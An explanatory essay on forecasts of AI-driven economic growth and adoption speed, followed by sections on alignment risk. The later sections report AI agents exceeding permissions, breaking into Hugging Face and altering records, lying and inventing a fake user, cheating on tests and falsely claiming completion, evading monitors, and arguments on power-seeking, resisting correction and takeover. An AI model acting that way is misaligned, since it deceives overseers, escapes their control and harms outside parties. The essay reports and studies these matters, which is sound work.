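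Full automation removes the ceiling on growth whatever the elasticity, because no task still depends on a fixed number of people. Growth is then limited by how fast the industrial base can copy itself, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* also points out. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, includes a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. Wages in the simulation fall by about 85% because labour is no longer scarce.

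The formula limits how rich an economy with weak links can become, but not how fast it gets there. A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of 16.6% a year. If AI took over the 90% of tasks at once and then doubled its output on them every year, the economy would grow by 82% in the first year, 22% in the fifth and 7% in the seventh. So the economists' case against a period of double-digit growth also depends on automation arriving slowly or bringing only modest savings.

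Weak links more directly challenge the claim that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit. If equipment keeps its weight of 0.3 but the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of equipment would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold. By the integration used earlier, with λ at 0.75, a decade at that level would produce about 18 years of progress, or about 42 if equipment grew 16-fold over the decade. With fixed equipment but an elasticity of 0.75, the figure is about 57 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments, and much less on the number of AI researchers.

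### Estimates from past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model of this kind to work out where past US growth came from. It finds that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people doing the same task. At that rate, 25 years after a machine takes over a task, productivity at that task is about twice what it would have been with people. Most of the benefit of automation comes from this later improvement. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

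Jones and Tonetti's projections vary widely with their assumptions. One critique, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), cites figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Another critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that even this is too slow and projects at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it assumes earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do.

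In the journal version of his essay, Jones writes that growth could eventually accelerate to more than 5% a year if AI automated almost all the weak links. He calls his view speculative and probably wrong in many respects.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the weak-link formula to the US economy over the next few years. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic at the end of June, after finishing his journal essay. The report is not an independent check on his earlier work, since it uses the same kind of model.

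Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2% a year. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and robotics does not advance greatly. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks it creates for people. The elasticity is 0.5 in every scenario.

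| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | effect similar to the internet's | able to do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it without AI | does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth | less than half a point faster | about twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
| Pay in cognitive jobs | little changed | roughly flat | 11.5% lower than without AI |
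| Pay in other jobs | little changed | higher | 34% higher than without AI |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Some of these details come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions.

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2030, and people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks. AI is therefore used in 12% of all work, and it cuts the cost of that work by 36%. Since labour accounts for 60% of costs, overall productivity rises by about 3%. Most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from the extra computers, buildings and other equipment that firms add because AI makes this capital more useful.

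The results therefore depend on how easily firms can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the cost of renting it. In the substantial scenario, that cost rises by 4.6% and the average wage ends up 1.9% higher than without AI. If firms could add any amount of capital at the old price, the average wage would be about 5.5% higher and, by the report's approximate formulas, GDP would be about 11% higher. If they could add no capital, the same formulas give a GDP gain of only about 3%, and the average wage would be roughly 10% lower than without AI. Owners of the existing capital would then receive more than the entire gain. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore hurt workers even while AI made the economy more productive.

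Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. The extreme scenario shows that growth can reach 15% despite weak links, at least briefly. It does so with an elasticity of 0.5 and without robots, but only because AI becomes very capable and firms adopt it within about four years.

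### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding and expect this to continue. They still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They are not making a forecast, and they do not discuss growth in 2080 or 2100.

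They suggest that forecasters ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then name a growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich by then, which sounds like a lot. The question is a useful check on careless forecasts, but the answers are weak evidence about AI because people judge what is plausible by their experience of an economy that grows by 2% a year.

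Moll and Imas also concede that even a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with unremarkable-looking numbers once automation removes the shortage of workers. They argue that this would require five conditions at the same time: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and explosive technological growth from automated research.

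Moll has bet $40,000 against $10,000 from MacAskill that, by the end of 2033, US GDP per person will not have risen 15% above its previous peak within a single year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists three other people who have staked a combined $250,000 on the same question. Imas is not part of the bet. At these odds, the bet favors MacAskill if he thinks the chance of such growth is even slightly above 20%. Moll would win even if growth peaked at 12%, so the bet does not directly test whether growth will reach double digits.

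**Automation across the economy.** How quickly firms adopt new technology is disputed, but even instant adoption would leave physical work to people until robots improve. About 62% of US workers do knowledge work, by Anthropic's count. If AI could do unlimited amounts of that work and none of the other 38% were automated, output could rise 2.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and ignoring the need for more capital. It could rise sevenfold if the displaced workers all moved to the remaining jobs. Spread over 15 years, those increases amount to annual growth of about 7% and 14%. Double-digit growth for that long is therefore barely possible without robots, and it would require office workers to become builders and nurses at an unprecedented scale and speed.

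Baumol's argument is strongest when applied to spending on what AI automates. In the example with 90% of tasks automated, those tasks fall to 47% of spending once AI has raised their output tenfold, and to 8% after a hundredfold rise. People may also prefer some services from a person, such as childcare or live music, however good the machines are. Land and some raw materials also stay scarce. New products could slow the shift in spending, since people who have enough light may still want longer lives or better entertainment. But that would require a steady supply of new products that take little human work to make.

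**Buyers and investment.** Imas illustrates the worry that there would be too few buyers with an island where machines catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts. The workers have no wages and the ten owners can eat only so much, so most of the machines stand idle. In his numerical version, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. When labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, GDP falls by nearly half, although the economy could produce far more than before. Imas doubts this would happen, because owners could invest their savings, people would find new things to want, and governments could give everyone a stake in the machines through a public investment fund. He still expects weak demand to slow growth somewhat.

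The need for investment could limit growth even with plenty of buyers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and that the shrinking consumer market could leave AI innovation with too little return. In the Anthropic report, the economy has capital worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. With those figures, for capital to keep pace with 10% growth, investment would have to be (10% + 5%) × 3.5, or about 52% of GDP, compared with about 25% at 2% growth. AI could lower the requirement by making equipment more productive, so that the economy needs less of it per unit of output. Firms have been willing to invest so far. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put AI investment at $380 billion in 2025, with about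 double that forecast for 2026, but the 2025 figure is only a little over 1% of US GDP.

Cyber incidents look like a weak reason to rule out double-digit growth, unless attacks become catastrophic or make firms afraid to let AI run anything important. GDP measures production, so a theft or a wrecked server lowers it only if work stops, and repairs add to it. The US economy produces over $30 trillion a year, so incidents would have to stop more than $600 billion of production to take two percentage points off one year's growth. The losses would have to grow by about that much again to have the same effect the next year.

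In the Anthropic report, automated research adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. This is largely because the model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP by 32%, research input also rises by 32%. By contrast, in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold every year. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technology.

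The extreme scenario also reaches 15% growth with almost no help from research, so not all five conditions are necessary. Cheaper work and more capital can produce a few years of double-digit growth on their own. Over 15 years, research would matter more, because the one-off gains from giving existing tasks to AI run out. Moll and Imas may still be right about the likely growth rate, but their argument depends mostly on the pace of automation, on spending and on investment.

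Other economists are less sure. For *AI and Growth*, the Clark Center asked panels of leading US and European economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next ten years. Most either agreed or were uncertain.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments about explosive growth and conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. They give three reasons. AI workers could multiply quickly, a short burst of automation would itself raise output a great deal, and AI workers could restore the feedback between population and ideas that may have driven growth before the twentieth century. In that feedback, twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce twice as much, and their extra ideas raise output further, which pays for still more workers.

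They consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, alignment problems and slow automation, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This conclusion is modest, because an objection can make an outcome unlikely without ruling it out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes their review and an earlier one by Tom Davidson as useful thought experiments, but considers their method limited.

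Much of the disagreement is about how long partial automation would last. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly consider AI that can do nearly everything, while weak links matter for as long as it cannot. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also challenges the economists on partial automation. In simulations with the GATE model, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% required automating closer to 50 to 70%. Under the weak-link formula, with 30% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output can rise at most 1.4-fold, or about twofold if workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in two to four years, so it could continue only if AI kept taking over new tasks rapidly.

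Technology could also change much faster than GDP. Statisticians calculate growth by weighting each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes almost free soon counts for almost nothing. A new product has no earlier price for comparison, so growth figures miss much of the benefit of having it at all. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell even says that real GDP "is not a quantity". A cheap pill that prevented dementia would add little to GDP, and the fall in spending on care homes would reduce GDP until families spent the money on other things.

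The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP figures can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include huge spending on data centres, even as they understate its wider effects on productivity. Moll could therefore win the bet even if the decade brought extraordinary inventions, and a construction boom could bring MacAskill closer to winning before AI had made anyone much better off.

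## The case that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues depends on firms adopting very capable AI within about four years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such changes to take decades. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and have since defended their reasoning in a newsletter of the same name.

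When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on institutions as much as on the technology. A normal technology can still have large effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. They describe what they see as the median outcome, but give no probabilities and do not try to say what would come after it.

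### From a new method to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | large language models | researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
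| Innovation in products | a code editor with AI built in | the last details are hard, and a system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | individuals make simple apps | people take time to learn, and risky uses require safety checks |
| Adaptation | software tailored to each person | organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Reliability matters because errors add up. An AI agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 67% of the time. Tests of models can hide this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

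The later stages also slow the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people already use it. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider adaptation the hardest stage to predict, because it often requires many people to act together. They point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Competition can also cancel out the gains from AI. If AI helps the lawyers on both sides of a case write twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

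### Electric motors in factories

The usual historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in US factories, and it took them about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity growth didn't surge until the 1920s, when it was about five percentage points a year higher than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for roughly half of that increase.

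A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned even when most of the machines stood idle. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, which was often inconvenient for the work. When owners switched to electricity, many at first replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some energy but worked much as before.

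The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings, with room overhead for cranes. But this usually meant building a new factory while the old one was still worth keeping. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new kind.

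Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes economists who explain such delays by the other investments a general-purpose technology requires, such as redesigned processes, retrained workers and new products. These investments often take decades, and much of the spending does not show up in the statistics.

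The comparison with electric motors gives reason to expect a delay, but not necessarily one of 40 years. AI reaches people through computers and networks they already have, and reorganising an office rarely requires a new building. The delay was about 60 years for steam, about 40 for electricity, and about 25 for computers, measured from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in US productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the delay for AI may be shorter than it was for electric motors.

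### Intelligence, power and supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system might get around obstacles like these. They argue that the word "intelligence" conflates what they call capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Power is the ability to change one's environment, so a model that can write a perfect contract has no power over a company until someone lets it sign one. People get most of their power from tools and accumulated knowledge, and AI adds to both. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and do not think it makes sense to call AI the more intelligent of the two.

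Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like chess, where computation lets a machine far outperform any person. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so they are unlikely to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasters are limited by the available data, not by biology. They argue that some events can't be predicted from that data, and that good teams already extract most of the information in it. Even if they are right, AI that only matched the best teams would make good forecasts far cheaper and more common.

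As AI takes over tasks, they expect people to spend more and more of their working time on AI control, which includes specifying what systems should do, limiting what they can do and monitoring the results. They do not want a person to approve every action, because people would start approving without checking, or the firm would lose to less careful competitors. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, and that people will keep the rest, including deciding what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns".

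Narayanan often cites radiology as a cautionary example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and doesn't attribute the expected growth to anything radiologists have been shown to do better than AI.

The industrial revolution also changed almost everyone's work, but *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether it is a good precedent. When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work, but it is less clear what they would do if machines took over that too. Supervision is also mental work, so if AI could do it as well and more cheaply, firms would have the same reason to automate it as anything else. Narayanan's prediction therefore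 depends on people choosing to keep supervision for themselves, even when their competitors do not.

### What the view implies for safety

If both benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, society has many chances to intervene after a company develops a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use these chances to build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover. This includes protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments, arguing that this would concentrate power and make the shock more sudden when the technology eventually spread.

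They also doubt that the alignment of any single system decides the outcome. A model that helps write a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who is selling shoes from one who is trying to steal a password. Access to the sender's private data would help, but it would create a new security risk. Much of the protection therefore has to come from defences such as email filters. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their guide and write that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan count alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected part.

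Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and slow adoption protects much better against some harms than others. It would give workers time to change jobs, but it offers less protection against misuse, because a hospital may need years to approve a new system while a criminal can start using it the same day. The hospital may also be slow to update its own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making powerful AI widely available so that defenders have it too, but defenders would still have to start using it quickly.

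### How fast people have adopted AI

Many people cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months as proof that AI is spreading at record speed. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is misleading to compare ChatGPT, as people usually do, with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with services that began with invitations or subscriptions. They add that ChatGPT seems to have needed another year to get from 100 million users to 200 million. But growth then picked up again, with OpenAI reporting 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

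The better reply from those who expect AI to spread slowly is that people often don't use the AI they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Most US doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

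Hours of use are a better measure of AI's spread than the number of users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only about 20% of adults after three years. But according to Narayanan's slides, people use generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI saves about a quarter of the time people spend working with it.

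Later surveys by the same economists found that AI use rose from about 4% of work hours in November 2024 to nearly 6% in August 2025. That is close to the share of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1899. The motors' share then grew by about 12% a year, while the AI share was growing by roughly 50% a year. At that pace, AI use would reach half of all work hours in five or six years instead of twenty. The two shares measure different things, however, and growth usually slows well before adoption is complete. Workers can also use chatbots without their firms reorganising around AI. Even so, this comparison accounts for how much people use AI, and AI still seems to be spreading faster than electric motors did.

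Some observers saw little change in ordinary life in 2026. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". These are impressions, and early effects may be hard to see in everyday life. Narayanan says that software engineers and AI researchers have had to adapt first.

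### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, AI can rewrite a firm's software, draft new procedures and teach the staff to use them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI should be unable to do any particular thing a person can, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this would not show that AI is like past technologies.

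Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better systems cannot remove them. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of what AI now does, and regulation or other outside constraints often keep the remaining steps slow. AI companies have also had to help customers adopt AI. In 2025, for example, OpenAI was sending engineers to work with firms such as the tractor maker John Deere.

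The reply is more convincing for hospitals and courts than for advertising or software, where firms need few permissions. New firms also have no old procedures to replace. In David's account, growing industries that were building new plants anyway were among the first to benefit from electric motors. A start-up organised around AI could take customers from an established firm long before that firm finished adapting, unless licences or regulations kept the start-up out.

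AI companies have even less reason to wait, since they can use their own systems internally before anyone else adopts them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the research tasks the company gives them that would take a person two to four hours. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They also argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the outside limits would remain. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

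Narayanan and Kapoor have given the possibility of recursive self-improvement more attention in 2026. In July, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a research organisation whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results. This is evidence that those agents could not yet run a research project alone, but it is weaker evidence of how much they could speed up a team in which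 people choose the questions and judge the answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI capabilities advance rapidly, so they do not regard new capability results as evidence against their view. Evidence against it would have to come from the later stages, for example if firms and public institutions reorganised within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues now want to help some of this faster change happen. In medicine, they ask whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing and how regulators could change their procedures. Such reforms would bring the benefits sooner but give society less time to adapt, so resilience would have to improve faster too.

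## The case that the benefits depend on alignment

Many of those who expect a technology explosion think its benefits depend on alignment. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, the systems' goals will largely determine where the discoveries lead. The faster progress goes, the more technology the systems could control before anyone notices a mistake. On this view, a century of progress in a decade could be very good or very bad. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the alignment of any one system will decide how AI turns out, because they expect people to keep control of what AI systems do.

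### The argument in five steps

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most contain these steps:

1. AI systems would do most of the research. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, so within three years people would contribute less than 1% of the thinking.
2. People could check less and less of the work. There would be too much of it, it would arrive too fast, and some of it would be too hard for them to follow.
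3. A system with unintended goals would direct the new technology towards them. More computers, money and influence help with almost any goal, and a system that people switch off cannot reach any. Such a system might therefore seek power and resist correction, whatever it ultimately wanted.
4. Errors could pass to successor systems, because each generation of AI would help to train and test the next.
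5. There might be no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but people could not correct a failure that ended their control.

AI companies already supervise some of this work only loosely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, while such companies now employ thousands of people. If 2,000 people had to check the work of two million AI researchers, each would be responsible for a thousand.

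The most disputed claims are that AI systems would pursue unintended goals on a large scale, and that people would get no second try.

The worry about goals comes from how companies train AI. People or automated graders score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to help and a model that only tries to score well will behave alike as long as the graders can tell good work from bad. They behave differently when the work is too hard to grade, which is also when people most need to trust it. It is unclear how often training produces a model that only seeks high scores, or whether seeking them would ever lead a model to plan to take control.

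The dispute over whether developers would get a second try at alignment is partly about speed. Because AI improves in steps, a badly aligned system might cause small failures before it could cause a large one, which would give developers time to find the cause. But a capable system might behave well until it no longer had to. An intelligence explosion could also compress years of progress into months or less, leaving little time between a system that can do limited harm and one that nobody can stop.

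### How strongly people hold the view

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue with near certainty that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They expect the system to take the energy and materials that people need to live, because it is pursuing some other goal and not because it hates people.

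Their case depends heavily on the idea that developers grow AI systems instead of designing their goals. Training adjusts a huge network until it behaves well, and the system ends up with whatever goals happen to produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who ate high-calorie food and produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. The comparison has a weakness, since developers can test a model and retrain it, and nobody could do this during evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that every such test takes place while the system is still too weak to take over, so it cannot show what the system would do once it was strong enough.

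Paul Christiano is less certain but expects the danger soon. He helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he speaks on this subject as a private citizen. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

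In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If nothing short of superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. All these numbers rest on one expert's judgement rather than on a model or a record of past cases.

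Chan and colleagues give no probability. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who all wrote in a personal capacity. The group argues that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it. The group counts this as one of three dangers of an intelligence explosion, some of which would remain even if AI were aligned.

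They also give reasons why people might keep control of AI. AI could far exceed people in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it did so generally, which would leave more time to respond. AI could also speed up safety research.

Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain of their conclusion only if every step of their argument is close to certain. The arguments by Christiano and by Chan and colleagues require much less certainty. Even a 10% chance of humans losing control is a strong reason to care whether the systems are aligned.

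### What AI agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence for this argument from real systems. In the largest, OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents found a way to work together and reached the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

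*Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of another incident, which happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a software project. When the project's maintainer resisted, the agent lied and invented another user to support its request.

Less dramatic cheating seems to be common. The AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from the developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of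 the time. In 29% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

These cases support the claim that training can produce systems that put completing a task ahead of the limits people set. They are weaker evidence that AI would try to take over, because the agents seem to have been pursuing their tasks, and none is known to have had a long-term plan of its own. They are also a poor guide to how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use, because testers look for misconduct and often switch off safeguards to find it.

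The incidents also show that people have so far had the chance to try again after a failure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI may have trained away particular failures without removing their cause. It notes that two categories of flagged behaviour remained almost exactly as common as before. It also cites the AI Security Institute's tests in simulated environments, where Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when its instructions didn't make clear whether it could use the internet. A test that developers write after an incident mainly shows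 whether the model would repeat that incident, so a model could score 0% on it and still act maliciously 12% of the time in other situations.

The Hugging Face incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on the time between a model's development and its deployment. The OpenAI agents were internal and still being tested when they attacked an outside company. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

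### Whether people can still oversee AI

Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended, so they try to catch misbehavior, often by having another AI system read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. This monitor can block an action before it does harm. Monitoring works only if the agent's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing.

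In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, on how oversight might weaken. The report drew on interviews with 25 experts. The institute then tracked the properties relevant to oversight in models it tested before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

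The institute's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. It also reports that when testers told models to escape from weak simulated containment, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

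Some of these results come from tests that asked models to hide something, so they do not show that models hide things unprompted. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, largely in tests that instructed it to. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to oversee. Its good record is then weaker evidence of alignment, because a low count of detected misconduct may mean that the model rarely misbehaves or that the monitor misses more. Ten detected cases imply about 11 real ones if the monitor catches 90% of misconduct, but about 33 if it catches 30%. Developers usually do not know the catch rate for kinds of misconduct they have not thought of.

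### AI as an alignment researcher

The hopeful reply is that AI could also speed up alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI in this way, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research* he says the difficulty of evaluating such research could be a barrier. Christiano's hopes also depend on AI doing this research. By Patel's account, he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, so he hopes AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

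Early evidence suggests that AI can do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, seeking power, making unsupported claims and sycophancy, which means giving up a true answer to agree with the user. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, use the test questions or significantly damage the small model's general abilities.

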